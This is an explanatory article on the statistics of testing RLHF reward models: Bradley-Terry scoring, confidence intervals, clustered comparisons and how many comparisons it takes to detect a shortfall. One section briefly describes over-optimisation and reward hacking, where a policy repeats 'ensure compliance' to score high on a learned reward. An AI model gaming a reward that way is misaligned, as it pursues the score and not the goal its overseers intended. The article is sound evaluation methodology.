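# How many simulated preference comparisons it takes to detect a reward-learning failure

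## Reward models, simulated comparisons and what counts as a failure

A reward model is a learned function that takes an output of an AI system, such as a chatbot's answer or a few seconds of a robot's movement, and returns a number meant to track how much some judge would like it. Engineers build one when they cannot write the goal down as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. A programmer would struggle to define good scrambling in terms of the robot's sensors, but most people could watch two attempts and pick the better one.

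Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses those choices to train a policy, the system that produces the outputs. People first compare outputs, a supervised-learning step then fits the reward model to their choices, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy until its outputs earn high scores. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) describe these steps in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and credit the 2017 work with popularising the method in its present form. The contractors in that work watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long, took three to five seconds over a typical pair, and supplied 700 choices for each of several simulated-robot tasks.

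The usual way to check a trained reward model is to test it on comparisons that were not used in training. Each comparison is one test item, made up of two outputs for the same prompt or task and a label for the preferred one. Pairwise accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the reward model scores the preferred output higher. Random guessing would average 50%. A reward model's measured accuracy also varies by chance from one test set to the next, and it varies less when the test sets contain more comparisons.

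### From comparisons to scores

The link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) still describes it as the default for reward modelling on pairwise data:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two outputs, and the sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose answer A scores 2.3 and answer B scores 1.2, a gap of 1.1. Since e^(−1.1) is about 0.33 and 1/1.33 is about 0.75, the model predicts that the judge will choose A 75% of the time. A gap of 2.2 gives 90%, and equal scores give 50%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the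 other. For a trajectory (a sequence of observations and actions), r is the sum of the rewards along the way.

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. In practice that means minimising a loss, averaged over the training comparisons:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

In the example, the loss is 0.29 if the judge chose A and 1.39 if the judge chose B. A reward model that gives both outputs the same score has a loss of log 2, or about 0.693, whichever one the judge chose (*OR Else*, 2026). The loss is small when the model scores the preferred output far above the other and large when the model scores that output far below. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

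The formula uses only differences between scores, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Adding five points to the score of every answer to a given prompt changes none of the predicted probabilities. A raw score of 7 therefore doesn't show whether an answer is good. Zhao concludes that a reward model should be judged by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to.

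Accuracy is the most familiar of these measures, and *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, uses it. Published accuracies are often modest. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) reports validation accuracies of 0.69 on a set of assistant dialogues and 0.76 on a set of summaries. The reward model in *OR Else*, a small trainable network on top of a frozen language model, was only 60–61% accurate on the 8,000 pairs used to train it. These accuracies are between 10 and about 25 points above chance, and an improvement of two or three points is easy to confuse with a lucky sample of test items.

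### Why researchers simulate the judge

With human labels, it is hard to say what counts as a wrong answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that two reasonable annotators may disagree, and that an annotator may favour a longer response because it looks more helpful, or a confident one that is false. When the reward model and the label differ, either could be wrong. Theory usually assumes that annotators choose according to an internal reward function, but nobody can inspect that function. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) gives this as the reason reward-learning research depends on simulated users.

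In a simulation, the researcher first picks a reward function, called the true reward. A program, the simulated labeller, then labels each comparison according to it, perhaps with deliberate errors. The researcher therefore knows the right answer to every comparison and can measure how well the finished policy behaves by scoring its outputs under the true reward. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark on this basis and stress that it also makes experiments quick. Simulated labels have been used since the modern method began. Alongside their 700 human choices, Christiano and colleagues trained on 350, 700 and 1,400 synthetic ones. More recently, *CRED* (2026) uses ten simulated users, each with a known set of reward weights, and *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses a synthetic labeller that follows the true reward.

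Cost is another reason to simulate comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted to measure small effects many times, which would have taken more human labels than they could afford. They used a six-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of the true reward and had it label 100,000 comparisons, 10,000 of which they held back for testing. At that scale, chance barely affects a simple accuracy figure, but many experiments use far fewer comparisons.

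A simulation shows only what happens under the true reward and the labelling rule that the researcher chose. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) shows how difficult that choice can be. Earlier evidence suggested that people who compare short clips respond more to regret (how far the behaviour falls short of the best available) than to the total reward in the clip. Regret took too much computation for the paper's tasks, so the simulated labeller compared whole trajectories instead. This seemed to imitate a person more faithfully, but it gave the reward model less detail to learn from.

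### Five failures

"The reward model is bad" is too vague to test. People use it to mean at least five more specific claims, each of which a measurement could contradict.

The simplest failure is an accuracy shortfall, in which the reward model's true pairwise accuracy is below the level a team requires, such as 75%. True accuracy is the model's accuracy over the whole population of comparisons from which the test set is sampled, so the test set only gives an estimate of it.

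Researchers who propose a training method usually claim instead that it produces more accurate reward models, on average, than the old method. The average is over training runs, each with its own random seed and data sample, because the same method produces a somewhat different reward model each time. A large enough test set can show which of two particular reward models is better without establishing which method is better on average.

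A reward model is miscalibrated when its predicted probabilities don't match how often the judge picks each output. For example, if it gives one output a 75% chance of winning in a set of comparisons and the judge picks that output in only 60% of them, the model is overconfident. Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure this, because it depends only on which output scores higher. Doubling every score in the earlier example widens the gap from 1.1 to 2.2 and raises the predicted probability from 75% to 90%, but accuracy stays the same. Gao and colleagues had this problem because their labeller always marked the output with the higher gold score, which discarded the information about how close the two scores were. They had to rescale the learned scores afterwards.

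Some failures are hard to detect because they affect only a rare kind of comparison. Suppose a reward model is right 80% of the time on ordinary prompts but only 50% of the time on medical ones, which make up 2% of the test set. Its overall accuracy would be 79.4%, and the 0.6-point drop would be easy to miss. A test set of 1,000 comparisons would include only about 20 medical ones. Zhao warns of this pattern both for groups of prompts and for minorities among the people whose preferences the labels record.

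The last claim concerns a policy that optimises the learned reward. It fails if that policy does badly under the true reward compared with a stated reference, such as the policy before optimisation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual pattern, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward rises for a while and then falls. In an example from *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024), an over-optimised language model was asked for a company that gives back to the community. It produced a paragraph that kept repeating "ensure integrity" and "ensure compliance", which scored 7.1 under the learned reward and −0.9 under the gold one. High accuracy does not rule out such failures. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found them in reward models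 with test accuracies of 93% to 98%.

Each of these claims needs its own test, and so its own number of comparisons. Detecting an accuracy shortfall requires counting right and wrong answers. Testing a claim about training methods also requires repeated training runs, which extra test items cannot replace. Detecting miscalibration requires enough comparisons at each level of predicted probability. If 200 medical comparisons are enough to test the medical prompts, a test set drawn at random needs about 10,000 items to contain them. Ordinary comparisons may never reveal bad behaviour under optimisation, because the test set does not contain the outputs where it occurs.

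Passing one test is also weak evidence of passing another. Wilde and Alonso-Mora constructed a small example in which a robot plans a path. Two estimates of a simulated user's reward weights were equally close to the true weights, yet each led to the better path in one of two similar tasks. Researchers therefore need to specify the failure before they can say how many comparisons it takes to detect it.

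### A small example: 60 right out of 100

Suppose a reward model gets 60 of 100 independent comparisons right, where guessing would average 50. The model appears to do better than chance. A hypothesis test measures how easily guessing could have produced the same result.

The test starts from a null hypothesis, the claim it tries to overturn, which here is that the true accuracy equals 50%. If that were so, the number of right answers would behave like the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin. A count of 60 or more, or of 40 or fewer, turns up in about 5.7% of such series. This figure is the p-value. The researcher compares it with a significance level fixed in advance, by convention 5%, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is no larger. Sixty right answers just miss. Sixty-one would do, with a p-value of 3.5%. (A common shortcut replaces the exact coin-toss probabilities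 with a normal curve; it gives 4.6% for 60 right answers and hence the opposite verdict, so it would be unwise to hang much on a result this close to the line.)

The significance level caps the risk of a Type I error, which is rejecting a null hypothesis that is true. *NLPStatTest* (2020), a toolkit for comparing language-processing systems, also describes the Type II error, which is failing to reject a null hypothesis that is false. Power is the probability of avoiding a Type II error. It depends on the number of comparisons and on the effect size, the distance between the truth and the null hypothesis. Suppose the true accuracy is 60%, ten points above the null hypothesis of 50%. A test of 100 comparisons would then reach the 61 right answers needed to reject the null hypothesis only about 46% of the time, so more often than not a researcher would fail to show that the reward model had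 learned anything.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) gives figures for a larger effect. If 65% of people prefer one of two dialogue systems, a test with 100 people has power above 80%, and a test with 25 has about 30%. Many fields treat 80% as the minimum acceptable power, and the smallest effect that a test detects with that power is its minimum detectable effect. For 100 comparisons tested against chance (50%), this is roughly 15 percentage points. Card and colleagues add that weak tests also distort the findings that reach significance. In the example, the true accuracy is 60% and the bar is 61%, so any result that clears the bar overstates the reward model's accuracy.

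A test for failure uses a different null hypothesis, that the reward model meets the requirement. If the requirement is 70% accuracy, a reward model that exactly meets it would get 60 or fewer out of 100 comparisons right in only about 2% of tests. A score of 60 therefore establishes that the model falls short of the requirement, even though the same score was not enough to show that it does better than guessing.

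One confidence interval is enough to answer both questions. It is a range computed from the test result, using a rule whose ranges would contain the true accuracy at least 95% of the time if the test were repeated many times with fresh comparisons. For 60 right out of 100, one standard rule gives 49.7% to 69.7%, which just includes the coin's 50% and just excludes the required 70%.

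## Confidence intervals for pairwise accuracy

The standard error measures how much a reward model's measured accuracy typically varies between test sets of the same size. Score each comparison 1 if the reward model gets it right and 0 if it gets it wrong, and let p be the true accuracy. A single score then has mean p and variance p(1 − p). The variances of independent comparisons add up, so the average of n of them has variance p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of that:

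$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The true accuracy p is unknown, so the standard error is usually calculated with the measured accuracy in its place. If measured accuracies from repeated samples follow a normal curve, about 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard errors of p. The normal interval therefore extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured accuracy. For a reward model that scores 75% on 100 comparisons, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25/100) = 0.0433, or 4.3 percentage points, and the half-width of the interval is 8.5 points.

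| Comparisons | Half-width at 60% accuracy | At 75% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.6 points | 8.5 points | 5.9 points |
| 500 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| 2,000 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Halving the width of a confidence interval takes four times as many comparisons. With 500 comparisons, a measured accuracy of 75% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 71% to 79%.

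### Small test sets and scores near 100%

The normal interval is unreliable when a reward model makes few mistakes. If the model gets 20 of 20 comparisons right, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, even though 20 comparisons aren't enough to prove the model perfect. If it gets 98 of 100 right, the interval is 95.3% to 100.7%, but accuracy can't exceed 100%.

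These oddities also make the interval exclude the true accuracy too often. Suppose the true accuracy is 98% and the test has 100 comparisons. The model makes no mistakes in 13% of such tests (0.98 to the power of 100), and the interval then shrinks to a single point at 100%. Across all such tests, the 95% interval contains the true accuracy only about 87% of the time. When the true accuracy is 75%, it does so a little over 94% of the time.

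Wilson's interval, published in 1927, fixes most of this. The normal interval uses the standard error at the measured accuracy. Wilson's method goes through the possible true accuracies instead, and keeps each one that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors from the measured accuracy. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

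where p̂ is the measured accuracy and z is 1.96. For 85 right out of 100, the first part of the numerator is 0.85 + 0.019 = 0.869, the part after the ± sign is 0.073, and the denominator is 1.038. The interval runs from 76.7% to 90.7%, against 78.0% to 92.0% for the normal formula. Its centre is 83.7%, which is the accuracy the model would have after about four more comparisons, half of them right. This pull towards 50% keeps the interval inside the possible range. Even after 100 right out of 100, Wilson's interval still reaches down to 96.3%.

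Clopper and Pearson's exact interval, from 1934, uses the coin-toss probabilities directly. Its lower end is the true accuracy at which a model would get 85 or more right in only 2.5% of tests, and its upper end is the accuracy at which it would get 85 or fewer right in only 2.5%. This gives 76.5% to 91.4%. The exact interval guarantees at least 95% coverage, meaning that at least 95% of such intervals contain the true accuracy, but it is usually wider than necessary. For 60 right out of 100, the exact interval given earlier, 49.7% to 69.7%, includes the 50% expected from guessing, while Wilson's interval, 50.2% to 69.1%, just excludes it. The two p-values for that result disagree in the same way and for the same reason, because Wilson's method still relies on a normal curve.

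Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that researchers should abandon the normal interval for small evaluations. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent items approximately follow a normal curve.) They drew true accuracies evenly between 0 and 100%, simulated 80,000 test sets of 3 to 100 questions, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. At 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained it 92.5% of the time. Wilson's interval and a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely both came close to their stated coverage, even on the smaller sets.

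The bootstrap did no better than the normal formula. It draws a new test set of the same size from the observed results, with replacement, computes the accuracy, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of those accuracies form the interval. If the model made no mistakes in the original test, it makes none in any resampled test, so the bootstrap interval also has zero width.

Bowyer and colleagues don't give a sample size above which the normal interval is safe, because that depends on the setting. Their average of 92.5% includes true accuracies close to 0 and 100%, where the normal formula is least accurate. For a reward model with 85% accuracy, Wilson's formula moves the ends of the interval by about 1.3 percentage points with 100 comparisons and 0.3 with 500. Standard software computes Wilson's interval in one line of code, so there is little reason not to use it. But for most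 reward-model tests, the choice of formula matters less than whether the comparisons are independent.

### Several comparisons from one prompt

A simulated labeller makes it easy to produce comparisons that aren't independent. With 100 robot trajectories, a researcher can form 4,950 pairs and easily label them all, but can choose at most 50 of those pairs without reusing a trajectory. If the reward model scores one trajectory far too high, it will probably get many of the 99 comparisons that involve it wrong. Chatbot prompts have the same problem, because a reward model that processes a question incorrectly tends to misrank several pairs of answers to it.

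Survey statisticians describe the loss of information with the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad \text{effective sample size} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here m is the number of comparisons per prompt. The intraclass correlation ρ measures how alike the results on one prompt are. It is 0 if getting one comparison right makes the model no more likely to get another from the same prompt right, and 1 if the model gets either all or none of each prompt's comparisons right.

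With 200 prompts, 10 comparisons per prompt, and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 2,000 comparisons carry as much information as about 540 independent ones. At 75% accuracy, the true half-width is 3.7 percentage points, while the formula for independent comparisons gives 1.9. Adding comparisons to the same prompts soon helps very little, because the effective sample size can't exceed the number of prompts divided by ρ, or 667 here.

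The Preference Proxy Evaluations benchmark, from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), shows how far the number of pairs can exceed the number of prompts. One half of it has 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, such as maths problems and coding tasks, and 32 responses to each. Those responses form 496 pairs per prompt, or nearly 1.27 million in total. Only a pair with one correct and one incorrect response can test a reward model. Most of the prompts have between 10% and 90% correct responses, which leaves between 112 and 256 usable pairs for a typical prompt, and at least 286,000 or so in total.

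If those 286,000 comparisons were independent, the confidence interval for a reward model with 65% accuracy would have a half-width of less than 0.2 points. If ρ is 0.3, again an assumption chosen for illustration, they carry no more information than about 8,500 independent comparisons, and the half-width is 1.0 point. Frick and colleagues sample only five pairs per prompt for their accuracy score. Under the same assumption, those 12,775 comparisons have a design effect of 2.2 and give a half-width of 1.2 points. Scoring all the remaining pairs would therefore reduce the half-width by only about 0.2 points.

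The number of independent prompts may be even lower than 2,555. Four language models each answered their own random draw of questions from the same five sources, so the same question can appear up to four times. The other half of the benchmark has 16,038 comparisons labelled by 6,120 people, and labels from the same person may also be correlated.

A researcher who has the individual results doesn't need to guess ρ. Clustered standard errors estimate the effect of the grouping from the data:

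$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{prompts}}\Big(\sum_{\text{comparisons}} (y - \bar y)\Big)^2}$$

In this formula, y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and ȳ is the overall accuracy. The formula adds up the deviations from ȳ within each prompt before squaring the total. If ȳ is 0.75, a prompt with five right answers out of five contributes (5 × 0.25)² = 1.56, while five right answers on five separate prompts would contribute 5 × 0.25² = 0.31. The standard error is therefore larger when results on the same prompt tend to agree.

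The prompt-level bootstrap serves the same purpose. It resamples whole prompts with replacement, keeps all of each prompt's comparisons, and recomputes the accuracy. It also works for scores that have no simple standard-error formula. When comparisons share trajectories instead of prompts, the researcher should resample the trajectories.

Both methods need a fair number of groups. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the idea on a language model's answers to school maths problems, many of which were variants of one template with the details changed. The standard deviation of the scores was 2.7 points for 100 problems from 100 templates, but 9.2 points for 10 variants of each of 10 templates. The ordinary 95% interval was no wider in the second case and contained the true score only 51% of the time. A bootstrap that resampled whole templates raised this coverage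 to 85%, and its coverage was 93% with 20 templates of five variants each.

For such concentrated tests, Qiu recommends estimating ρ from earlier results and multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. In the maths data ρ was 0.74, so 10 templates of 10 variants had a design effect of 7.7, and the widened intervals had close to their stated coverage. In a second dataset of programming tasks grouped by software project, ρ was only about 0.04. Neither dataset consists of preference comparisons, and the two values differ so much that it would be unsafe to use either one for a reward model.

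### Tied scores and best-of-four questions

A reward model sometimes gives both outputs the same score. Ties are rare for models that output a decimal number, but common for a language model that grades answers from 1 to 10. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) treats a comparison as correct only if the preferred output scores strictly higher, so a tie counts as a mistake. *RewardBench 2* gives partial credit for ties to language models that rate answers, such as half a point when the correct answer shares the top rating with one other.

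The rule for scoring ties can matter more than sampling error. Suppose a model ties on 6% of comparisons and gets 75% of the others right. Its accuracy is 70.5% if ties count as wrong, 73.5% if they count as half right and 75% if the researcher drops them. This 4.5-point spread is larger than the half-width of a 95% confidence interval for 500 comparisons. If ties count as half right, Wilson's formula and the exact interval don't strictly apply, because they assume each result is either right or wrong. The researcher can instead estimate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the individual scores by √n.

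Frick and colleagues leave out every comparison in which the human voter chose "tie". This reduces n and means the accuracy covers only comparisons in which the voter had a preference.

Most of *RewardBench 2* uses sets of four responses, one correct and three incorrect, instead of pairs. The reward model must score the correct response above all the others, so random guessing averages 25%. These scores don't convert directly into pairwise accuracy, because the correct response takes part in all three comparisons, so they are not independent. If they were, a model that won each comparison 90% of the time would get 73% of the questions right, and random guessing would get 12.5% right instead of 25%.

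Each set of four counts as one item in the confidence interval. If a model gets 40% of 160 sets right, the interval's half-width is 7.6 points. Splitting the sets into 480 pairs would narrow the interval without adding information, as would counting many pairs from one prompt as separate items.

### Averages over small categories

*RewardBench 2* contains 1,865 prompts in six categories, and its headline score is the average of the six category scores, weighted equally regardless of category size. The table gives the scores of the paper's top-ranked model, an eight-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2. The paper's score tables don't include confidence intervals, so the half-widths here come from the normal approximation. The half-width for Ties is only a rough guide, because the Ties score combines accuracy with a check on the gaps between the model's scores for different answers.

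| Category | Prompts | Leading model's score | 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 84.6% | 3.2 points |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 66.3% | 7.3 |
| Maths | 183 | 77.6% | 6.0 |
| Safety | 450 | 96.7% | 1.7 |
| Focus (staying on topic) | 495 | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Ties (several correct answers) | 102 | 81.2% | 7.6 |
| Plain average | 1,865 | 84.1% | 2.1 |

The standard error of a plain average of category scores is the square root of the sum of the squared category standard errors, divided by the number of categories. Here that gives a confidence interval with a half-width of 2.1 points. A single category of 1,865 prompts with the same score would have a half-width of 1.7 points, and about 1,140 prompts would be enough for 2.1 points. The three smallest categories (instruction following, maths and ties) hold 24% of the prompts but contribute 91% of the variance. Adding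 prompts to these categories would make the headline score more precise, but adding several hundred on safety would make little difference.

The second-ranked model scored 82.1%, two points behind the first. A gap of that size is hard to judge from separate intervals because both models answered the same prompts, which a paired test can account for.

The six categories don't widen the interval as clusters do, even though results within a category resemble each other, because the benchmark always includes all six in fixed numbers. Qiu shows the difference with maths problems grouped by subject and difficulty. The ordinary 95% interval contained the true score 58% of the time when each simulated test used only some of the groups, and 99% of the time when every test had the same mix.

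Using part of a benchmark for development makes its small categories even smaller. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) drops the Ties category and sets aside 100 prompts from each of the others to develop its method. That leaves 60 prompts for testing instruction following and 83 for maths. At a score of 50%, the half-width for 60 prompts is 12.7 points. The paper averages each score over three attempts, which reduces the randomness in the judge's answers. It doesn't reduce the uncertainty from having so few prompts, because all three attempts use the same 60.

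### What published intervals include

Ma and colleagues are among the researchers who publish confidence intervals. Their benchmark tests whether reward models can recognise what a particular user wants. It has 767 comparisons on arts and entertainment, 989 on lifestyle and 1,074 on society and culture. Each user supplies only one question, so the comparisons don't cluster by user. The 95% Wilson intervals for six reward models have half-widths of 2.7 to 3.6 points, about what the formulas predict for tests of this size.

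On arts questions, one model scored 66.7% (interval 63.3% to 70.0%) and another scored 66.1% (62.7% to 69.4%). Both scored clearly higher than the weakest model, at 48.6%, but the data give hardly any reason to rank one of the two above the other. The paper therefore goes too far when it concludes that these intervals confirm its rankings as statistically robust.

An interval can also measure how much a result varies between training runs. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) propose a training method that uses information about how strong each preference is. They trained on human comparisons 30 times, with a new division into training and test data each time, and report the mean accuracy with a 95% interval "assuming normality", which is a fairly mild assumption for an average over 30 runs. They also tested each trained model on *RewardBench 2*, which uses the same prompts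 for every run. The interval for that test therefore leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of prompts, which the formulas above measure.

Neither kind of interval covers differences in how the software runs the model. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, a post by the maintainers of the original RewardBench software, describes a user who got different accuracies by changing only the batch size, the number of texts processed at once. The maintainers tested one reward model on 985 comparisons and got accuracies of 76.4% with a batch size of 1, 77.1% with 5 and 77.6% with 20. The batch size slightly alters the computed scores, which can reverse the order of two outputs whose scores are close. Before the maintainers changed how the program prepared the text, another model's accuracy rose from 43.1% with a batch size of 1 to 47.7% with 5.

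Interconnects puts the unavoidable error from such causes at 1–3% for most results. The sampling half-width for 985 comparisons at 76% accuracy is about the same size, at 2.7 points. A larger test set reduces only the sampling error, so researchers who want to measure differences of a point or two also need to run every reward model with the same software and settings, and to publish those settings with the scores.

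## How many comparisons show that one reward model falls short

A researcher computes a confidence interval after a test. The same arithmetic, run backwards before the test, gives the number of comparisons to collect.

Suppose a team requires its reward model to be at least 75% accurate and wants to detect a true accuracy of only 70%. The null hypothesis is that the model meets the requirement, and the team rejects this hypothesis if the measured accuracy falls below a threshold. The threshold must be low enough that a model with a true accuracy of exactly 75% scores below it in at most 5% of tests, but high enough that a model with a true accuracy of 70% does so in at least 80% of tests.

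Write p₀ for the required accuracy, p₁ for the true one, and q for 1 − p in each case. Let α be the significance level (here 5%) and β the risk of missing the shortfall (here 20%, so the power is 80%). If measured accuracies follow a normal curve, the two conditions are

$$\text{bar} \le p_0 - z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{p_0q_0}{n}}, \qquad \text{bar} \ge p_1 + z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{\frac{p_1q_1}{n}}$$

The z values are distances along the normal curve, measured in standard errors: 1.645 leaves 5% of the curve in one tail, and 0.842 leaves 20%. With 100 comparisons the conditions contradict each other, because the bar must be at most 67.9% and at least 73.9%. As n grows, both limits move towards each other. They meet when

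$$n = \left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{p_0q_0} + z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{p_1q_1}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

In the example, the numerator is 1.645 × 0.433 + 0.842 × 0.458 = 1.098. Dividing by 0.05 and squaring gives 482.2, so the team needs 483 comparisons. The cutoff is 71.8%, so 346 or fewer right answers count as a shortfall.

| Required accuracy | 10 points short | 5 points short | 2.5 points short | 1 point short |
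|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 151 | 600 | 2,389 | 14,878 |
| 75% | 125 | 483 | 1,895 | 11,695 |
| 90% | 69 | 253 | 954 | 5,728 |

Each time the shortfall halves, the number of comparisons roughly quadruples. To be detectable, a shortfall must span a more or less fixed number of standard errors, about two and a half here. Halving the shortfall therefore costs as much as halving the width of a confidence interval. (The ratio isn't exactly four because p₁ also changes a little.)

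This test is one-sided because the team only wants to know whether the model is worse than required. A two-sided test would also reject the null hypothesis for an unusually good score. It uses 1.960 instead of 1.645 and needs 610 comparisons to detect the five-point shortfall.

The formula is standard in factory quality control, which deals with defective parts instead of wrong answers. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, works through a production line whose defect rate may have risen from 10% to 20%. A one-sided 5% test with 90% power needs 102 parts. The same calculation applies to a reward model that should be 90% accurate but is only 80% accurate, for which the table gives 69 comparisons at 80% power. Because counts move in whole steps and the normal curve is smooth, NIST also gives a correction that adds 1 divided by the shortfall.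 This raises the 102 to 112, and the 483 comparisons above to 503.

All these numbers treat the requirement as exact. If a team's 87% target is really the measured accuracy of last month's model, the target has a sampling error of its own. Sabr Research's *Power Analysis for Benchmark Design*, a tutorial with code, finds that telling 85% from 87% takes 4,724 items per model when each model has its own sample. Against a fixed 87%, the same two-sided test takes about 2,300. (Running both models on the same comparisons usually costs less, but it calls for a paired test.)

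### Testing against guessing

The formula becomes simpler when the question is whether a reward model has learned anything at all. The required accuracy is then 50%. Let δ be the margin over 50%, so that a model with 60% accuracy has a δ of 0.1. Near 50%, both square roots in the formula are close to 0.5, which leaves

$$n \approx \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{4\delta^2}$$

The α/2 makes the test two-sided, like the coin-toss test of 60 right answers out of 100. At a 5% significance level and 80% power, n is about 1.96/δ². A model with 60% accuracy needs about 196 comparisons, one with 55% needs 785, and one with 52.5% needs 3,140.

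At 90% power the constant is 2.63. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) uses this figure and applies the formula to votes between pairs of language models, where the margin δ is the distance of one model's win rate from 50%. Lee looked at 34 pairs on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers from two models, using only pairs with at least 200 votes after dropping ties. In most pairs one model was clearly better, and the median margin of 32 points would take just 26 votes to detect. In six of the pairs the win rate was within ten points of 50%, and the median margin among those six, 7.2 points, would take about 506 votes.

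Lee suggests estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes and using that estimate to plan the main test. In Lee's example, one model wins 56% of 50 pilot votes, so the main test needs about 731 votes. But a pilot of 50 is too small to support that figure, because the 95% Wilson interval for 28 wins out of 50 runs from 42% to 69%. The main test would need about 2,900 votes if the true win rate were 53%, and about 180 if it were 62%. It is safer to plan for the smallest shortfall the team would act on, which doesn't depend on a pilot.

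### A planted failure

With a simulated labeller, a researcher can build a failure of known size into a reward model and work out whether a test would find it. Take a model that partly rewards length. For each comparison, let T be the difference between the two outputs' true rewards, and let N be their difference in length, rescaled to have the same spread. Assume that both are normal with a mean of zero and that they are independent, so longer outputs are no better or worse on average. The learned difference is

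$$L = T + cN$$

where c sets how much the model cares about length. The correlation between true and learned differences is ρ = 1/√(1 + c²). (This ρ has nothing to do with the intraclass correlation between comparisons on one prompt.)

The model gets a comparison right when T and L have the same sign. To find how often that happens, plot each comparison as a point with T on the horizontal axis and N on the vertical one. The cloud of points is perfectly round, so the share of points in any wedge drawn from the centre depends only on the wedge's angle. The true preference changes sides at the vertical line T = 0, and the learned preference changes sides at the tilted line T + cN = 0. The model is wrong only in the two opposite wedges between those lines. Each wedge has an angle of arccos ρ, out of a full circle of 2π, so

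$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\arccos\rho}{\pi} = \frac12 + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

If a healthy reward model has a correlation of 0.9, then c is 0.48, the angle between the lines is 25.8 degrees, and the accuracy is 85.6%. Planting the failure by raising c to 0.75 lowers the correlation to 0.8, widens the angle to 36.9 degrees, and lowers the accuracy to 79.5%. It also raises the share of variance in the learned differences that length accounts for from 19% to 36%.

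For a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, the sample-size formula gives

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.351 + 0.842 \times 0.404}{0.0613}\right)^2 \approx 225$$

With only 100 comparisons, the test would catch this failure about half the time. When it did, the measured shortfall would average about nine points, although the true shortfall is six. A milder failure, with a correlation of 0.85 and an accuracy of 82.3%, would take about 740 comparisons to detect. A more severe one, with a correlation of 0.7 and an accuracy of 74.7%, would take about 75.

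The figure of 225 applies when comparisons are independent and labels always match the true reward. Wrong labels increase the number needed. If the test draws five comparisons from each prompt, the earlier design effect of 2.2 raises the number to about 495 comparisons, which requires 99 prompts.

The arcsine formula also assumes that rewards and noise are normally distributed. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same assumption to derive how accuracy should relate to over-optimisation. The reward models trained for the paper didn't follow the derivation closely, and some with similar accuracies behaved quite differently when a policy optimised them. So the planted failure is a reasonable way to choose the number of comparisons for an accuracy test, but the arcsine formula shouldn't be used to predict what optimisation will do.

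### Power by simulation

The formulas stop working once the test has features that they leave out, such as shared trajectories, partial credit for ties or an average over unequal categories. A researcher can then estimate power by running the planned test many times on a computer:

1. Choose a true reward. In the length example, this means drawing T from a normal curve.
2. Plant a failure of the smallest size worth detecting, for instance by setting c to 0.75.
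3. Draw n comparisons in the way that the real test will draw them. If the real test has five pairs per prompt, the simulated one should too.
4. Label each comparison according to the true reward, adding whatever errors the real labeller is likely to make.
5. Score the comparisons with the faulty reward model and run the planned significance test.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with fresh comparisons, perhaps 10,000 times.
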